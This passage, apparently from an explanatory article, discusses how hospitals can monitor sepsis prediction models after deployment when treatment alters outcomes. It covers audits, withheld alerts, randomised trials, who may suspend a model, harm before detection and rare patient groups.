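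The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment decisions are more complicated, and the AUROC can change for other reasons, such as a new case mix. But the examples still show that monitoring must record treatments and patient outcomes as well as the accuracy of predictions.

One partial solution is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this can give valid alarms about calibration if treatment decisions depend only on information in the record, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant over time. The second condition could fail if clinicians gain or lose trust in the model.

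Heavy reliance on the model also makes monitoring harder. If clinicians treat nearly everyone above a certain risk, almost no untreated high-risk patients remain to monitor. In simulations where the risk changed mainly for those patients, this reliance substantially delayed detection of the change.

### Audits, withheld alerts and trials

Random audits correct for the closer examination of flagged patients, but not for the effects of treatment. They are the easiest remedy to justify ethically when staff only have to read existing records. If the diagnosis requires a biopsy or another invasive test, auditing healthy-looking patients exposes them to risk for little personal benefit, and the hospital may have to rely on follow-up instead.

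Withholding alerts for a randomly chosen share of patients gives cleaner evidence about the predictions. The model scores every patient, but clinicians do not see its output for this group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such hold-out groups as a source of unbiased data for retraining. Clinicians may still treat these patients on their own judgement, so the outcomes reflect usual care rather than no treatment.

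The groups have to be fairly large. If a hospital withholds alerts for 10% of its 200 weekly patients, the group includes one septic patient a week, so collecting 109 such patients takes about two years. Withholding alerts is also easy to defend ethically while nobody knows whether they help, but becomes much harder to defend once a trial has shown that they save lives.

Randomising treatment itself can speed up or slow down detection, depending on which patients' risks change. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where clinicians could arrange a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Compared with letting clinicians choose, randomisation sped up detection when risks changed among patients with follow-up, but slowed it when they changed among patients without follow-up, because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

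A randomised trial tests whether patients do better when clinicians use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which compare outcomes between patients whose caregivers have access to the model and patients whose caregivers do not. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes in care during the same period can cause the difference.

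Such a trial could have exposed the radiotherapy policy as harmful even though the AUROC looked good. But it needs many caregivers and patients, and its result applies only to the model version and treatments in use at the time. Hospitals can hardly repeat the trial every few months, so they still need audits between trials. And if clinicians already have good reason to believe that withholding a treatment is harmful, they should not randomise patients to test this.

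### Authority to suspend the model

An alarm helps patients only if someone acts on it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits. It also calls for agreed procedures for investigating drift and reverting to an earlier version. Regulators place most surveillance duties on manufacturers, so the hospital has to decide who can take these steps on any given day.

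Hospitals may need to act quickly when their patients change. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that users had to deactivate a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to such a change.

The person responsible also needs help to interpret an alarm. A broken data feed, a new definition of sepsis, successful treatment and a real decline in the model's performance can all change the same chart, and each needs a different response. For example, retraining the model on data in which treatment prevented bad outcomes could make it rate high-risk patients as low-risk.

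Suspending the model can also harm patients, because a model whose sensitivity has fallen to 0.70 may still find patients whom staff would otherwise miss. The plan should therefore specify how staff will look for sepsis while the model is off. If the decline affects only one ward or group of patients, the plan can allow the hospital to turn off alerts for that ward or group alone.

### Harm before detection and groups that are too rare

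Monitoring detects a decline through its effects on patients, so some harm occurs before detection. When sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 at a hospital with ten septic patients a week, the model misses one extra patient each week. The CUSUM chart takes an average of 14 weeks to signal. If verifying outcomes takes two more weeks, the model will have missed about 16 extra patients by the time of the alarm. Lowering the chart's limit would reduce that number but cause more false alarms.

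Monitoring may never raise an alarm for rare groups. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 patients and 5% of them have sepsis. A hospital with 200 patients a week would see one septic patient from the group about every two years. Collecting 109 would take about 200 years, and collecting even the ten needed to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 would take nearly 20 years.

A network of 50 such hospitals could collect those ten in under five months if they all recorded the group in the same way. Collecting the 109 patients needed to detect a smaller fall would still take about four years, during which the hospitals' equipment and treatments would probably change. The combined result could also hide a failure at one hospital, because that hospital might have seen only two or three of the patients.
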